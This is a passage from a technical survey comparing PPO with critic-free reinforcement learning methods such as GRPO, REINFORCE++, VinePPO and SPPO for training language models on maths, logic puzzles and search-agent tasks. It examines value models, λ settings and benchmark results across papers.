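In DeepSeek's test, PPO finished just behind GRPO once λ was set to 1. Other teams that compared the algorithms in 2025 got different rankings. One team ranked PPO last on maths problems with a Python tool, behind GRPO and a variant of REINFORCE++, while another ranked it first on logic puzzles, ahead of GRPO and REINFORCE++. A third team had no trouble training models of up to 32 billion parameters with plain PPO at λ = 1, but a fourth found that λ = 1 made PPO unstable.

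### What REINFORCE++ keeps from PPO

Jian Hu (2024), in *reinforce plus plus*, a blog post from December 2024, introduced REINFORCE++ as the old REINFORCE rule with several of PPO's techniques added. He puts the word "proposed" in quotation marks, which is fair, since the method mostly combines existing parts. It keeps four things from PPO:

- a KL penalty on each token, as part of the reward
- the probability ratio and its clipping
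- several minibatch updates on each batch of responses
- normalization and clipping of the rewards

REINFORCE++ drops PPO's value model and GAE. This makes it close to PPO with λ = 1, γ = 1 and a value model that always predicts 0. With those settings, GAE gives each token an advantage equal to the final reward minus the KL penalties from that token onwards. REINFORCE++ uses these same advantages, normalized over the batch as in many PPO implementations.

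At λ = 1, comparing PPO with the basic form of REINFORCE++ therefore tests whether the value model's predictions are a better reference reward than the batch average. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with 90% of responses correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct. The rewards have a variance of 0.25 around the batch mean of 0.5. A value model that has learned the two success rates reduces this to 0.09, but one that swaps them raises it to 0.73, nearly three times the variance without a value model.

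A group mean provides the same information about the prompt without a second network. With 16 responses to a prompt, the error of the mean has a variance of 0.09/16, or about 0.006. A value model can then improve on the group mean only by scoring partly written responses. PPO should therefore have a larger advantage over basic REINFORCE++ than over GRPO or the group-mean variant of REINFORCE++.

### How the PPO comparison changed between versions

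Hu's main claim in the blog post is that REINFORCE++ is "more stable than GRPO and faster than PPO". The January 2025 version of the paper includes PPO in one experiment, on general-domain prompts, and in a comparison of training times. Later versions include a test in which the model can write and run Python code to solve maths problems.

| | General-domain test, January 2025 | Tool-use test, later versions |
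|---|---|---|
| λ | Not stated | 1 |
| Policy learning rate | 0.0000005 | 0.000001 |
| Value learning rate | 0.000009 | 0.000005 |
| Value warm-up | Not stated | Not stated |
| Clipping range ε | 0.2 | Probably no effect |
| PPO's performance | About level | Behind |
| Training time | PPO 60 hours, REINFORCE++ 42 hours | Not stated |

In the January version, Jian Hu and colleagues call the performance of REINFORCE++ and PPO comparable, though PPO took 1.4 times as long. Hu is also the first author of the OpenRLHF paper, which gives the same learning rates for Llama 2, so they probably came from the framework rather than from a search for this comparison. Without knowing λ, we can't tell whether PPO reached the same level with a good setting or despite a bad one. The time saving is more reliable because it comes mostly from not running a critic.

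The tool-use test is better documented. Hu and colleagues started from the 7-billion-parameter base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and sampled 16 responses per prompt, with rewards of 0 or 1. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. HMMT and CMIMC, like AIME, are mathematics competitions for school students.

| Benchmark | PPO | GRPO | REINFORCE++, group-mean variant |
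|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.20 | 31.66 | 30.83 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.66 | 21.87 | 27.18 |
| HMMT 2024 | 18.43 | 17.70 | 18.95 |
| HMMT 2025 | 15.00 | 16.97 | 17.91 |
| CMIMC | 23.95 | 24.68 | 25.62 |
| Average | 21.85 | 22.58 | 24.10 |

Hu and colleagues write that their variant beats both PPO and GRPO on all benchmarks, but GRPO scores higher on AIME 2024. The variant beats PPO on all five benchmarks, by 2.25 points on average. About half of that lead comes from AIME 2025, where its 5.5-point lead amounts to fewer than two of the 30 problems. On the other four benchmarks, the average lead is 1.4 points. Averaging over 32 attempts removes most of the randomness from sampling answers but not from training, and the table has only one score per method. The gap between PPO and GRPO is even smaller, at 0.7 points.

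This PPO baseline was better configured than those in the ReMax and RLOO papers. Jian Hu and his colleagues set λ to 1, which suits long responses. Both learning rates match those of Open-Reasoner-Zero, the large PPO project discussed below, which also supplied some of the training problems. PPO still came last, which is decent evidence that the value model added little on this task.

However, they don't say how often they updated the value model, only that they used on-policy optimization, which usually means one gradient step per batch. Open-Reasoner-Zero updated its value model 12 times per batch, so a value model limited to one update may have learned too slowly.

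Hu and colleagues left the basic form of REINFORCE++ out of this test because they found that subtracting the group mean was crucial for stable training on such hard problems. PPO subtracts no group mean, yet its results were close to GRPO's, so its value model probably had some of the same stabilizing effect. Here, a value model apparently worked better than a batch average but no better than a group mean.

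The latest version of the REINFORCE++ paper concludes that a method without a value model "can be more efficient and effective than traditional PPO". The 2024 post claimed only that the method was faster than PPO. The evidence that it is more effective comes mainly from this one table and applies to the group-mean variant.

### PPO ahead on logic puzzles

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) got nearly the opposite result in *Logic-RL*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the model must work out who is which from their statements. A program generates the puzzles and checks the answers. The model received 1 point for the required format, 2 for a correct answer, and negative points for failures.

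Xie and colleagues report that PPO had "significant advantages in both accuracy and reward", with REINFORCE++ second and GRPO third. They had chosen a modified REINFORCE++ for their main experiments, so they had no obvious reason to favour PPO. But their comparison consists of smoothed training curves, without final scores or repeated runs.

Logic-RL doesn't give PPO's λ, value learning rate or value warm-up. It gives γ = 1, but in the formula for REINFORCE++. It therefore can't be counted as evidence for PPO at λ = 1, though its PPO runs may well have used that value.

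The paper gives settings only for its main REINFORCE++ run, which used fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven characters, a batch size of 8, a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 3,600 training steps. Responses grew from an average of 500 tokens to about 2,000 over the first 1,000 steps. Accuracy on puzzles with two to eight characters rose from 19% to 89%.

These puzzles could suit a value model well because their difficulty is visible in the prompt. Before training, the model solved 40% of puzzles with three characters and 2% of those with seven. A value model can learn this pattern from the number of characters alone, whereas REINFORCE++ uses the batch mean as the baseline for every puzzle. With only 8 prompts in a batch, that mean also depends a lot on which puzzles the batch contains.

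The value model also trains on the same puzzles repeatedly. If the batch size counts prompts, 3,600 steps amount to 28,800 prompts, or about six passes over the data. A contradiction in the middle of a deduction may also be easier to recognize than a mistake in a long competition problem.

But this explanation doesn't account for why GRPO did worse than REINFORCE++. GRPO's group mean also adjusts for a puzzle's difficulty, so it should have done at least as well. Dividing by the standard deviation may have hurt GRPO, or the shared settings may have suited it badly. Xie and colleagues describe no hyperparameter search for any of the three methods, so a weak GRPO run is as possible here as a weak PPO run is in other papers.

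PPO led, but Xie and colleagues report that it was 138% slower than REINFORCE++, which presumably means that it took 2.4 times as long to do the same number of steps. If the curves compare the methods after equal numbers of steps, they don't show which one was ahead after equal time. The team's choice of REINFORCE++ for its main run is reasonable even if PPO was better per step.

### Plain PPO at large scale

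Jingcheng Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, set out to reproduce the growth in accuracy and response length that DeepSeek had reported for R1-Zero. They used PPO instead of GRPO to train Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 129,000 maths and reasoning problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

| Setting | PPO in Open-Reasoner-Zero |
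|---|---|
| λ and γ | Both 1 |
| Clipping range ε | 0.2 |
| KL penalty | None |
| Policy learning rate | 0.000001 |
| Value learning rate | 0.000005 |
| Value initialization | Base model with a random output layer |
| Responses per batch | 64 to each of 128 prompts |
| Gradient steps per batch | 1 for the policy, 12 for the value model |

Open-Reasoner-Zero calls this "vanilla PPO", but clipping has no effect with a single policy step per batch, and λ = 1 removes bootstrapping. The algorithm is nearly the same as Vanilla PG, the method with a value model that beat the PPO baseline in the RLOO paper. The success of Open-Reasoner-Zero therefore supports keeping a value model, but is no evidence for clipping or for a λ below 1.

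The settings also give the value model a head start. Both learning rates rise linearly over the first 50 gradient steps. The policy takes one step per batch, so it reaches its full learning rate after 50 batches, while the value model needs only about four. This has some of the effect of value warm-up, although the policy is never frozen. (The random output layer has weights between −√5 and √5, according to the paper. With thousands of inputs of about unit size, that would put the first predictions in the tens, so the range may be a misprint.)

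Reward and response length rose at all four model sizes, and training did not collapse. In a direct comparison, the training reward rose quickly and levelled off at about 0.8 with λ = 1, while with λ = 0.95 it rose slowly and fluctuated, and response length was also unstable. Hu and colleagues also favoured λ = 1 in tests on a Llama 3.1 model with different training data. Together with DeepSeek's result, this makes a good case for λ = 1 on long maths responses. A γ below 1 shortened the responses and limited performance.

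They also found that training worked best without a KL penalty in either the reward or the loss. At λ = 1, a penalty in the reward would have heavily affected early tokens.

The paper contains no GRPO run. Instead, Hu and colleagues compare their 32B model's scores with those published for DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek trained from the same base model.

| Benchmark | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (PPO) | DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B |
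|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 48.1 | 47.0 |
| MATH500 | 92.2 | 91.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.5 | 55.0 |

The two models perform about equally well, although Hu and colleagues describe their results as superior. Their model leads by a third of a problem on AIME and by three problems out of 500 on MATH500. The two teams also used different data. After 1,100 steps, Hu and colleagues trained their 32B model for another 100 steps on about 13,000 problems that it had solved fewer than 4 times in 64 attempts, so some of the score may come from this extra stage rather than from PPO.

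The other claim, that PPO needed only a tenth of the training steps, depends on the size of a step. PPO's 1,200 steps used 8,192 responses each, or 9.8 million in total. R1-Zero used 512 responses per step. If DeepSeek's 32B run did too, ten times as many steps would come to about 6 million responses. PPO may therefore have needed more data than GRPO.

There is some direct evidence that the value model was useful. The NeurIPS version of *Open-Reasoner-Zero* reports that the value model learned to recognize repetitive text and give it low values. Notes by Hu, Han and colleagues show this token by token for a bad response.

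At λ = 1 the benefit is a little indirect. Suppose the value model predicts 0.5 at first and 0.05 once the response starts repeating itself, and the answer is wrong. The tokens before the repetition get an advantage of −0.5, and the thousands of repetitive tokens after it starts get −0.05. GRPO would give all of them the same negative advantage. PPO concentrates the penalty on the tokens generated while the outcome was still uncertain, which should make the gradient less noisy. The team credits this with more stable training, but without a critic-free run on the same data we can't tell how much it helped.

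### Instability at λ = 1 with few problems

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents evidence against λ = 1. In its experiments with only a few training problems, PPO was unstable at λ = 1 and stable at lower values. Its experiments on response length used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that already wrote long solutions, with a limit of 20,000 tokens.

Their explanation concerns the loss, averaged over the T tokens of a response with a reward r at the end. It is easiest to follow with a value model that predicts 0 everywhere. The token d steps before the last then has an advantage of λᵈr, and the average over the response is

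r(1 − λᵀ) / (T(1 − λ))

PPO's loss is the negative of this average. At λ = 0.95, the average is about 20r/T for a long response. For a correct answer with r = 1, the loss is −0.02 at 1,000 tokens and −0.002 at 10,000, so the shorter response has the lower loss. For a wrong answer with r = −1, the signs reverse and the longer response has the lower loss. The authors conclude that a λ below 1 favours short correct answers and long wrong ones.

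At λ = 1 they expect noise that grows in proportion to response length, and possibly a bias towards short responses, correct or not. Neither problem appears in the simple example above, because the average advantage is r at any length, so both would have to come from errors in the value model. If every step's surprise had the same error e, the average advantage would be off by e(T + 1)/2, which grows with length.

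But at λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel, so the advantage contains the error of only one prediction. If that prediction is wrong by 0.2, the advantage is wrong by 0.2, whether the response has 100 tokens or 10,000. Responses also grew longer at λ = 1 in Open-Reasoner-Zero, which is evidence against a general bias towards short responses.

A simpler explanation for the instability is that advantages at λ = 1 are noisy, so each update needs many responses. Open-Reasoner-Zero averaged over 8,192 responses per policy update. An update based on 64 responses would have about 11 times as much noise, since noise falls with the square root of the number of responses. When training uses only a handful of problems, the responses in a batch also resemble each other, so an unlucky update pushes many of them the same way.

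The amount of data also matters for the value model. In the first 1,100 steps of the 32B run, Open-Reasoner-Zero used about 141,000 prompts from a set of 129,000, so the value model was trained on most problems only about once. It had to make predictions on unfamiliar problems, where they were probably poor, and a λ below 1 would carry those errors into the policy updates.

A value model trained repeatedly on the same few problems can learn how solutions to them usually go. Its predictions may then be accurate enough for a lower λ to reduce noise without adding much bias. If so, both findings about λ could be correct.

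A lower λ may also look more stable because the policy learns less. With an uninformative value model and λ = 0.95, the policy barely learns from most of a long response, so it has less opportunity to go wrong. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* also links length to loss with a plot in which the loss falls as responses get longer, but both change during training, so the correlation can't show that the loss causes the change in length.

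### Which differences could reverse the ranking

The table lists the conditions for PPO in the two rankings and in Open-Reasoner-Zero. The Logic-RL figures for data and response length come from the main REINFORCE++ run.

| | Tool-use test | Logic-RL | Open-Reasoner-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO's place | Last of three | First of three | No other algorithm |
| λ | 1 | Not stated | 1 |
| Task | Competition maths with Python | Logic puzzles | Maths and reasoning |
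| Response length | Not stated | 500 to 2,000 tokens | Rising during training |
| Responses per prompt | 16 | Not stated for PPO | 64 |
| Problems | Not stated | Under 5,000 | 129,000 |

λ can clearly move PPO's own results, and Open-Reasoner-Zero is the one project here that isolates its effect. But λ is a poor explanation for why PPO won on puzzles and lost with the Python tool. PPO lost at λ = 1, the value that usually works best on long responses. If Xie and colleagues also used 1, something else caused the difference. If they used 0.95, PPO won with a setting that has hurt it elsewhere. λ could explain the reversal only if the puzzles favour a lower value, which is possible with an accurate value model and responses that start at 500 tokens.

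The number of responses per prompt may better explain the conflicting rankings. A larger group gives critic-free methods a more accurate reference reward, so a value model adds less. This could explain why PPO beat basic REINFORCE++ on puzzles but did not beat the group-mean variant, which used 16 responses per prompt. It doesn't explain why GRPO came last on the puzzles, and neither team varied the group size.

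The projects differ in task, response length and amount of data, so the effect of the task can't be separated from the effects of the other two. Hu and colleagues found that PPO performed better when they replaced the 7,500 training problems of the MATH benchmark with a mixed set of 57,000. But the larger set also contained different kinds of problems, and without a critic-free run on each set, we can't tell whether the change in data affects how PPO ranks against critic-free algorithms.

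The settings of the critic-free methods may matter as much as PPO's. Logic-RL used a modified REINFORCE++ with the KL penalty in the loss, while the tool-use test used a group-mean variant, so the name refers to two different algorithms. GRPO was slightly ahead of PPO in one ranking and well behind it in the other, and neither paper describes a search over GRPO's settings. Running the same versions of all three algorithms on both tasks, with λ = 1 and equal numbers of responses, would at least show whether the rankings conflict because of the task.

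## Later critic-free papers: which of them tune PPO

Neither of the papers with conflicting rankings describes a search over PPO's settings. Kazemnejad and colleagues had already done such a search in October 2024 for the paper that introduced VinePPO, and their tuned PPO still performed worse than VinePPO. Some later papers put less work into PPO. One mentions a search over batch sizes and the learning rate, one uses sensible settings without a search, and one doesn't run PPO. Papers on search agents also disagree about how the algorithms rank, although in one of them PPO trails mostly because of an inconsistent average.

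### VinePPO: a tuned PPO that still loses

In VinePPO, Kazemnejad and colleagues replace the value model with sampling. They split each solution into reasoning steps and sample nine continuations from the current policy at the start of each step. The share of correct continuations is the estimated value at that point. If three of the nine continuations sampled before a step are correct, and six of the nine sampled after it are correct, every token in the step gets an advantage of 6/9 − 3/9 = 1/3. Unlike GRPO and RLOO, VinePPO therefore credits each step separately.

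Their search covered more PPO settings than the ReMax, RLOO and REINFORCE++ teams reported trying.

| Setting | Values tried | Chosen for PPO |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.95 to 1 | 1 |
| KL weight β | 0.0001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Sampling temperature | 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Responses per prompt | 8, 16, 32 | 8 |
| Responses per batch | 256, 512 | 512 |
| Passes over each batch | 1, 2 | 2 |
| Learning rate | No search listed | 0.000001 |
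| Clipping range ε and value clipping | No search listed | 0.2 |

Every value chosen in the search lies at one end of its range. λ can't go above 1, but a larger batch or a lower temperature might have improved PPO further. The search used only RhoMath, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and Kazemnejad and colleagues reused the settings for DeepSeekMath 7B. They don't report a value warm-up or a separate value learning rate.

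Even so, the tuning favoured PPO. VinePPO used PPO's settings unchanged. RLOO and GRPO started from the same settings, and only their KL weight was tuned further. All methods had the same budget of 64 training responses per question, not counting VinePPO's extra continuations. PPO's KL penalty was in the loss, so DeepSeek's concern that PPO penalizes long responses doesn't apply here.

VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO, RLOO and GRPO with both models, on both MATH and GSM8K. The gap was wider on MATH, where the tuned 7B PPO model scored 42.8%. That model needed 2.8 times as many steps as VinePPO to reach its best accuracy, but VinePPO's steps took 1.9 times as long, so VinePPO was about 1.5 times as fast. For the 1.1B model, Kazemnejad and colleagues report that VinePPO needed a ninth of the steps and a third of the time, although their average step times of 80 seconds for PPO and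 380 for VinePPO imply that it was only 1.9 times as fast.

PPO can therefore be outperformed even after a serious hyperparameter search. But VinePPO also outperformed GRPO and RLOO, so the result supports estimating step-by-step credit more accurately rather than dropping it. PPO uses its value model to estimate that credit.

Kazemnejad and colleagues say that PPO and VinePPO differ only in how they estimate values, but the two also differ in λ. PPO ran at λ = 1, while VinePPO subtracts neighbouring values, as PPO would at λ = 0. In the example above, suppose the true values are 1/3 before the step and 2/3 after it. With a perfect value model, PPO at λ = 1 gives the step an advantage of 2/3 when the solution turns out correct and −1/3 when it doesn't. The advantage averages 1/3 under both methods, but its standard deviation is 0.47 for PPO and about 0.22 for VinePPO. A run with sampled values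 and λ = 1 would show how much of VinePPO's gain comes from a better reference reward alone.

### What the value model got wrong

Kazemnejad and colleagues measured the value model's errors by sampling 256 continuations from each reasoning step and treating the share of correct ones as the true value. They counted a prediction as accurate if it came within 0.05 of that share. With the 7B model on MATH, the value model's accuracy started low and rose to 65%, while VinePPO's estimates were accurate between 70% and 90% of the time.

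These percentages probably overstate how accurate both methods are. An estimate from nine continuations is always a multiple of 1/9, and neither 4/9 nor 5/9 is within 0.05 of one half. VinePPO can score so well only if the true value is near 0 or 1 at most steps, where prediction should be easy. The value model also became less accurate towards the end of a solution, although the outcome should be clearer by then. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that it memorizes how the training solutions begin and fails on the more varied later steps.

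They also report that the value model explained 70% to 90% of the variance in true values, which they take as a sign that it was well trained. A value model can explain that much variance and still perform near chance at picking the best of five next steps, as this one did. Suppose the policy solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and each step raises or lowers these chances by 10 percentage points. A value model that predicts only each problem's average success rate would explain 94% of the variance but rank the steps no better than chance.

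Such a value model provides decent reference rewards but evaluates individual tokens poorly. This helps explain why λ = 1 worked best, since PPO then doesn't use the model's predictions for later tokens.

Sampling temperature also mattered, though few comparisons discuss it. When Kazemnejad and colleagues raised it from 0.6 to 1.0, VinePPO learned faster but PPO diverged. They suggest that more varied responses are harder for the value model to evaluate.

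### Which later papers ran PPO

Three later papers show how differently researchers treat PPO:

- Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, propose Dr. GRPO, which removes two divisions from GRPO.
- Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, propose Reinforce-Rej, which skips prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong.
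- Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, propose a PPO variant with a simpler value model. It is not critic-free, but they print the commands for their PPO runs.

The table compares later critic-free papers with VinePPO. It includes hand-picked successors to GRPO and one paper with published commands, so it can't show how common tuned PPO runs are.

| Paper | PPO run | λ | Value warm-up | Search over PPO's settings | Training seeds |
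|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinePPO | Yes | 1 | Not reported | Six settings, including λ | Not reported |
| Dr. GRPO | No | – | – | – | – |
| Reinforce-Rej | Yes | Not in main text | Not in main text | Batch size, minibatch size, policy learning rate | Not in main text |
| SPPO | Yes | 1 | 50 batches | Not reported | Not reported |

**Reinforce-Rej.** Xiong and colleagues say they tuned every algorithm to its best performance by "fully optimizing the hyper-parameters". The three settings they name don't include λ or anything else specific to the value model. They also say they followed most of the verl library's recommendations, so the search may have been small. The scores below are average accuracies (%) on three maths benchmarks. RAFT++ trains only on correct responses, with PPO's probability ratio and clipping.

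| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |

PPO trails GRPO by 3.8 points on Qwen and 1.5 on Llama. It also trails plain REINFORCE on Qwen but beats it by 2.7 points on Llama. GRPO sampled four responses to each of 1,024 prompts per batch. If PPO sampled only one response per prompt, GRPO had four times as much data per batch.

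Xiong and colleagues argue that GRPO does well mainly because it ignores prompts whose responses are all wrong. A good value model would do nearly the same for PPO. If the reward for a wrong answer is −1, a value model that correctly predicts failure outputs about −1, and the advantage is close to zero. If it outputs −0.2 instead, every token gets an advantage of about −0.8, which pushes the policy strongly away from each response without teaching it what would work better.

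That could explain part of PPO's deficit, but the ablation doesn't fully support the argument. Xiong and colleagues found that REINFORCE's reward improved when they removed prompts whose responses were all wrong, but not when they subtracted the group mean from the rewards, which also cancels those prompts' contribution to the update.

They also disagree with Ahmadian and colleagues about clipping. RAFT performed worse with the probability ratio but no clipping than with neither, and they attribute this to rare but very large ratios. Both teams appear to have taken two gradient steps per batch, so clipping may matter in some runs even when it is rarely triggered.

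Liu and colleagues compare **Dr. GRPO** with GRPO, not PPO. Its advantage is RLOO's multiplied by a constant, so the RLOO experiments are the closest available comparison with PPO. Their paper still helps in judging PPO baselines because they checked the PPO loss in five open-source projects, including TRL, OpenRLHF, verl and Open-Reasoner-Zero. They report that all five divide the loss by response length, which PPO's formula doesn't do. PPO in these projects would then penalize long wrong answers too lightly, as GRPO does. Comparing Dr. GRPO with PPO in one of these libraries would therefore change both the length correction and the value model.

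Liu and colleagues do list scores for two models that other teams trained with PPO. Their own 7B model averages 51.4% on five benchmarks, against 46.6% for SimpleRL-Zero and 45.9% for Open-Reasoner-Zero with its longer response limit. Most of this lead comes from the 30 problems of AIME 2024. On the other four benchmarks, Open-Reasoner-Zero averages slightly higher, 54.0% against 53.5%. The models also had different training data, so the scores are weak evidence about the algorithms.

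DAPO and OPO also modify GRPO. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets a token's probability rise further before clipping acts. According to Xiong and colleagues, it raises the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and keeps the lower limit at 0.8. All five people who wrote VC-PPO, a study of why PPO fails on long responses, also contributed to DAPO, so the team had unusual experience with PPO. A direct comparison between DAPO and a PPO variant came later, with VAPO.

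*On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) introduces OPO, which samples responses as GRPO does but weights the group's mean reward by response length. If two correct responses have 200 tokens each and two wrong ones have 400 and 800, the weighted mean is 400/1,600 = 0.25, compared with an unweighted mean of 0.5. The correct responses then get an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Longer responses tend to produce larger gradients, so moving the mean towards their rewards reduces the noise. OPO also takes only one gradient step per batch and has no KL penalty, which removes several of the settings that GRPO shares with PPO.

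### What SPPO's launch commands reveal

SPPO keeps PPO's clipped objective and a value model, but the value model takes only the prompt as input. It predicts the chance of a correct answer, and every token in the response gets the reward minus that prediction. Wang and colleagues tested it on the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. "Default" in the table means that the command doesn't specify the setting, so verl's default applies.

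| Setting | PPO, 1.5B | SPPO, 1.5B | PPO, 7B | SPPO, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ and γ | Default | Not used | Default | Not used |
| Policy and value clipping | Default | Default | Default | Default |
| Responses per prompt | Default | Default | Default | Default |
| Passes over each batch | Default | Default | Default | Default |
| Policy learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
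| Value learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Prompts per batch | 256 | 256 | 512 | 512 |
| Policy minibatch | 128 | 128 | 32 | 32 |
| Value minibatch | 256 | 128 | 32 | 32 |
| Value warm-up | 50 batches | None | 50 batches | None |
| Training length | 1,000 batches | 1,000 batches | 200 batches | 200 batches |

Wang and colleagues give λ = 1 and γ = 1 for PPO in the text. The commands don't set either value, so the runs match the text only if verl's defaults were also 1. The commands also don't specify a verl version, so anyone who reruns them later could get different values.

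The commands also contradict the text in places. The text gives a value learning rate of 0.000005, but both PPO runs used twice that. It also gives a KL weight of zero, but the commands for RLOO and ReMax apply a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001.

The 200 batches of the 7B run seem to include the warm-up. If so, PPO's policy stayed frozen for a quarter of the training and then learned from only 150 batches, while SPPO's policy learned from all 200. On the 1.5B model, the warm-up takes only 5% of the run.

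GRPO had a larger advantage in data. Its commands set eight responses per prompt, while PPO's don't set a number and so use verl's default. That default is presumably one, because SPPO's commands don't set a number either and Wang and colleagues describe SPPO as using a single response. GRPO would then have trained on eight times as many responses per batch as PPO, yet it led by only 1.0 point on the 7B model.

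| Method | Average, 1.5B | Average, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0 | 52.5 |
| PPO | 44.1 | 56.4 |
| ReMax | 46.7 | 57.1 |
| RLOO | 46.2 | 57.0 |
| GRPO | 47.1 | 57.4 |
| SPPO | 48.1 | 58.1 |

PPO improved the 7B model by 3.9 points but made the 1.5B model slightly worse. In an ablation, Wang and colleagues stopped PPO after 500 steps because its scores were collapsing. They blame bias from GAE over thousands of tokens, but with λ and γ both at 1, noise is a more likely cause. Each policy update averaged over 128 responses, one per prompt, compared with 8,192 responses in Open-Reasoner-Zero, so the updates were about eight times as noisy. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* also found PPO unstable with the same 1.5B model at λ = 1.

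SPPO had equally small batches and didn't collapse, which is some evidence that PPO's token-by-token predictions did harm. But on the 1.5B model, SPPO also had a lower value learning rate, twice as many value updates per batch and no warm-up. The 7B comparison is cleaner because only the warm-up differs among the settings in the commands. SPPO leads by 1.7 points on the 7B model, compared with 4.0 on the 1.5B.

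SPPO also weakens the argument that a value model has to double training memory. With a 1.5B value model, the 7B policy scored 58.6, no worse than with a 7B value model, and peak memory fell by 12.8%. A smaller value model might not work for ordinary PPO, because predicting success from the prompt alone, as SPPO does, may be easier than estimating a value at every token.

### Search agents: conflicting rankings again

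A search agent answers a question by writing queries, reading the results and deciding whether to search again. *Search-R1* (2025) trains such agents with reinforcement learning, and several later projects build on its setup. All the models below belong to the Qwen2.5 family.

| Paper | Model sizes | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| *Search-R1* | 3B and 7B | GRPO learns faster but collapses; PPO stays stable; final rewards similar |
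| *ZeroSearch* (2025) | 3B | REINFORCE ahead of GRPO and PPO |
| *R-Search* (2025) | 3B and 7B | GRPO generally ahead of PPO |
| Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *ReSeek* | 3B and 7B | GRPO ahead; PPO unstable |
| Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* | 7B | REINFORCE ahead; GRPO least stable |

*Search-R1* and *R-Search* both attribute PPO's slow start to a value model that needs time to become useful. Value warm-up is meant to fix this, so the slow start may be avoidable. Despite this shared explanation, *Search-R1* recommends PPO for its stability, while *R-Search* recommends GRPO for its higher reward.

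Xu and colleagues report a lower average accuracy for PPO (0.422) than for REINFORCE (0.437) or GRPO (0.433), but they calculate the averages differently. PPO's is the mean over all seven benchmarks. The other two are each the mean of two group averages, one for the three single-step benchmarks and one for the four multi-step benchmarks. This gives more weight to the single-step benchmarks, where scores are higher, and so raises the REINFORCE and GRPO averages relative to PPO's.

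| Algorithm | Reported average | Mean over seven benchmarks | Mean of the two group averages | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.437 | 0.425 | 0.437 | 1.39 |
| GRPO | 0.433 | 0.422 | 0.433 | 1.49 |
| PPO | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.434 | 1.97 |

With either method applied consistently, the three algorithms' scores are within 0.004 of each other. REINFORCE's advantage is that it reached the same accuracy with about 30% fewer searches than PPO. On single-step questions, it searched about once, while PPO searched twice. Needing fewer searches is a good reason to choose REINFORCE, as Xu and colleagues did for their proposed method, Search-R1++.

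The prompt affected accuracy more than the algorithm did. Search-R1 prompts the model to reason each time it receives new information. When Xu and colleagues replaced this prompt with one that lets the model search or answer directly, PPO's average across all seven benchmarks rose from 0.403 to 0.422. Under the original prompt, the PPO policy eventually began to produce more and more reasoning tags, and its performance collapsed.

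PPO's stability also depended on the reward. Xu and colleagues replaced exact match, which requires the right answer word for word, with a score that gives partial credit for overlapping words. The PPO policy then stopped answering many questions, because not answering scored zero, the same as a wrong answer. Penalties of 0.1 for not searching and 0.1 for not answering fixed this and raised PPO's average to 0.429.

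These results suggest why PPO was unstable in ReSeek but not in Xu's comparison of the algorithms. The two projects share most of the setup:

| | ReSeek | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | Natural Questions and HotpotQA | Same |
| Search | 2018 Wikipedia, top three passages | Same |
| Prompt | Reason, search, then judge the result | Search or answer directly |
| Reward | Includes a reward for each correct judgment | Exact match |
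| PPO | Unstable | Stable |

Li, Tang and colleagues require explicit reasoning after every search, as Search-R1's prompt does, and Xu and colleagues saw PPO collapse under that prompt. The additional rewards in ReSeek also give the value model more to predict. But the prompt can't fully explain GRPO's lead in ReSeek, because PPO stayed stable with it in the original Search-R1 experiments. The lead also isn't uniform. For the base models, the two algorithms have about the same average, because PPO's scores in one column are out of line with the rest.

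Paying for searches may also change which method is cheaper for training search agents. REINFORCE and GRPO sample several episodes per question in these setups, and each episode sends its own queries. *ZeroSearch* avoids the fees by simulating the search engine, but notes that repeated rollouts cost more with a real one. A team that pays per query might therefore save money with PPO if PPO needs only one episode per question and doesn't search twice as often in each.

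## Training the value model before the policy: VC-PPO, VAPO and T1

Training the value model before the policy, known as value warm-up, might prevent the slow start that *Search-R1* and *R-Search* report for PPO. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) combines warm-up with a change to λ in a method called Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). VC-PPO raised AIME accuracy from 5.6% to 41.9%. But the paper's PPO baseline started from a badly matched value model, and Open-Reasoner-Zero successfully trained the same 32B base model using PPO without a separate warm-up.

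### Why a copied reward model shortens responses

Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition maths. An automatic check returned 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and there was no KL penalty. The PPO baseline followed RLHF practice in setting λ to 0.95 and starting the value model as a copy of a reward model. As soon as training began, responses became much shorter and accuracy on AIME fell.

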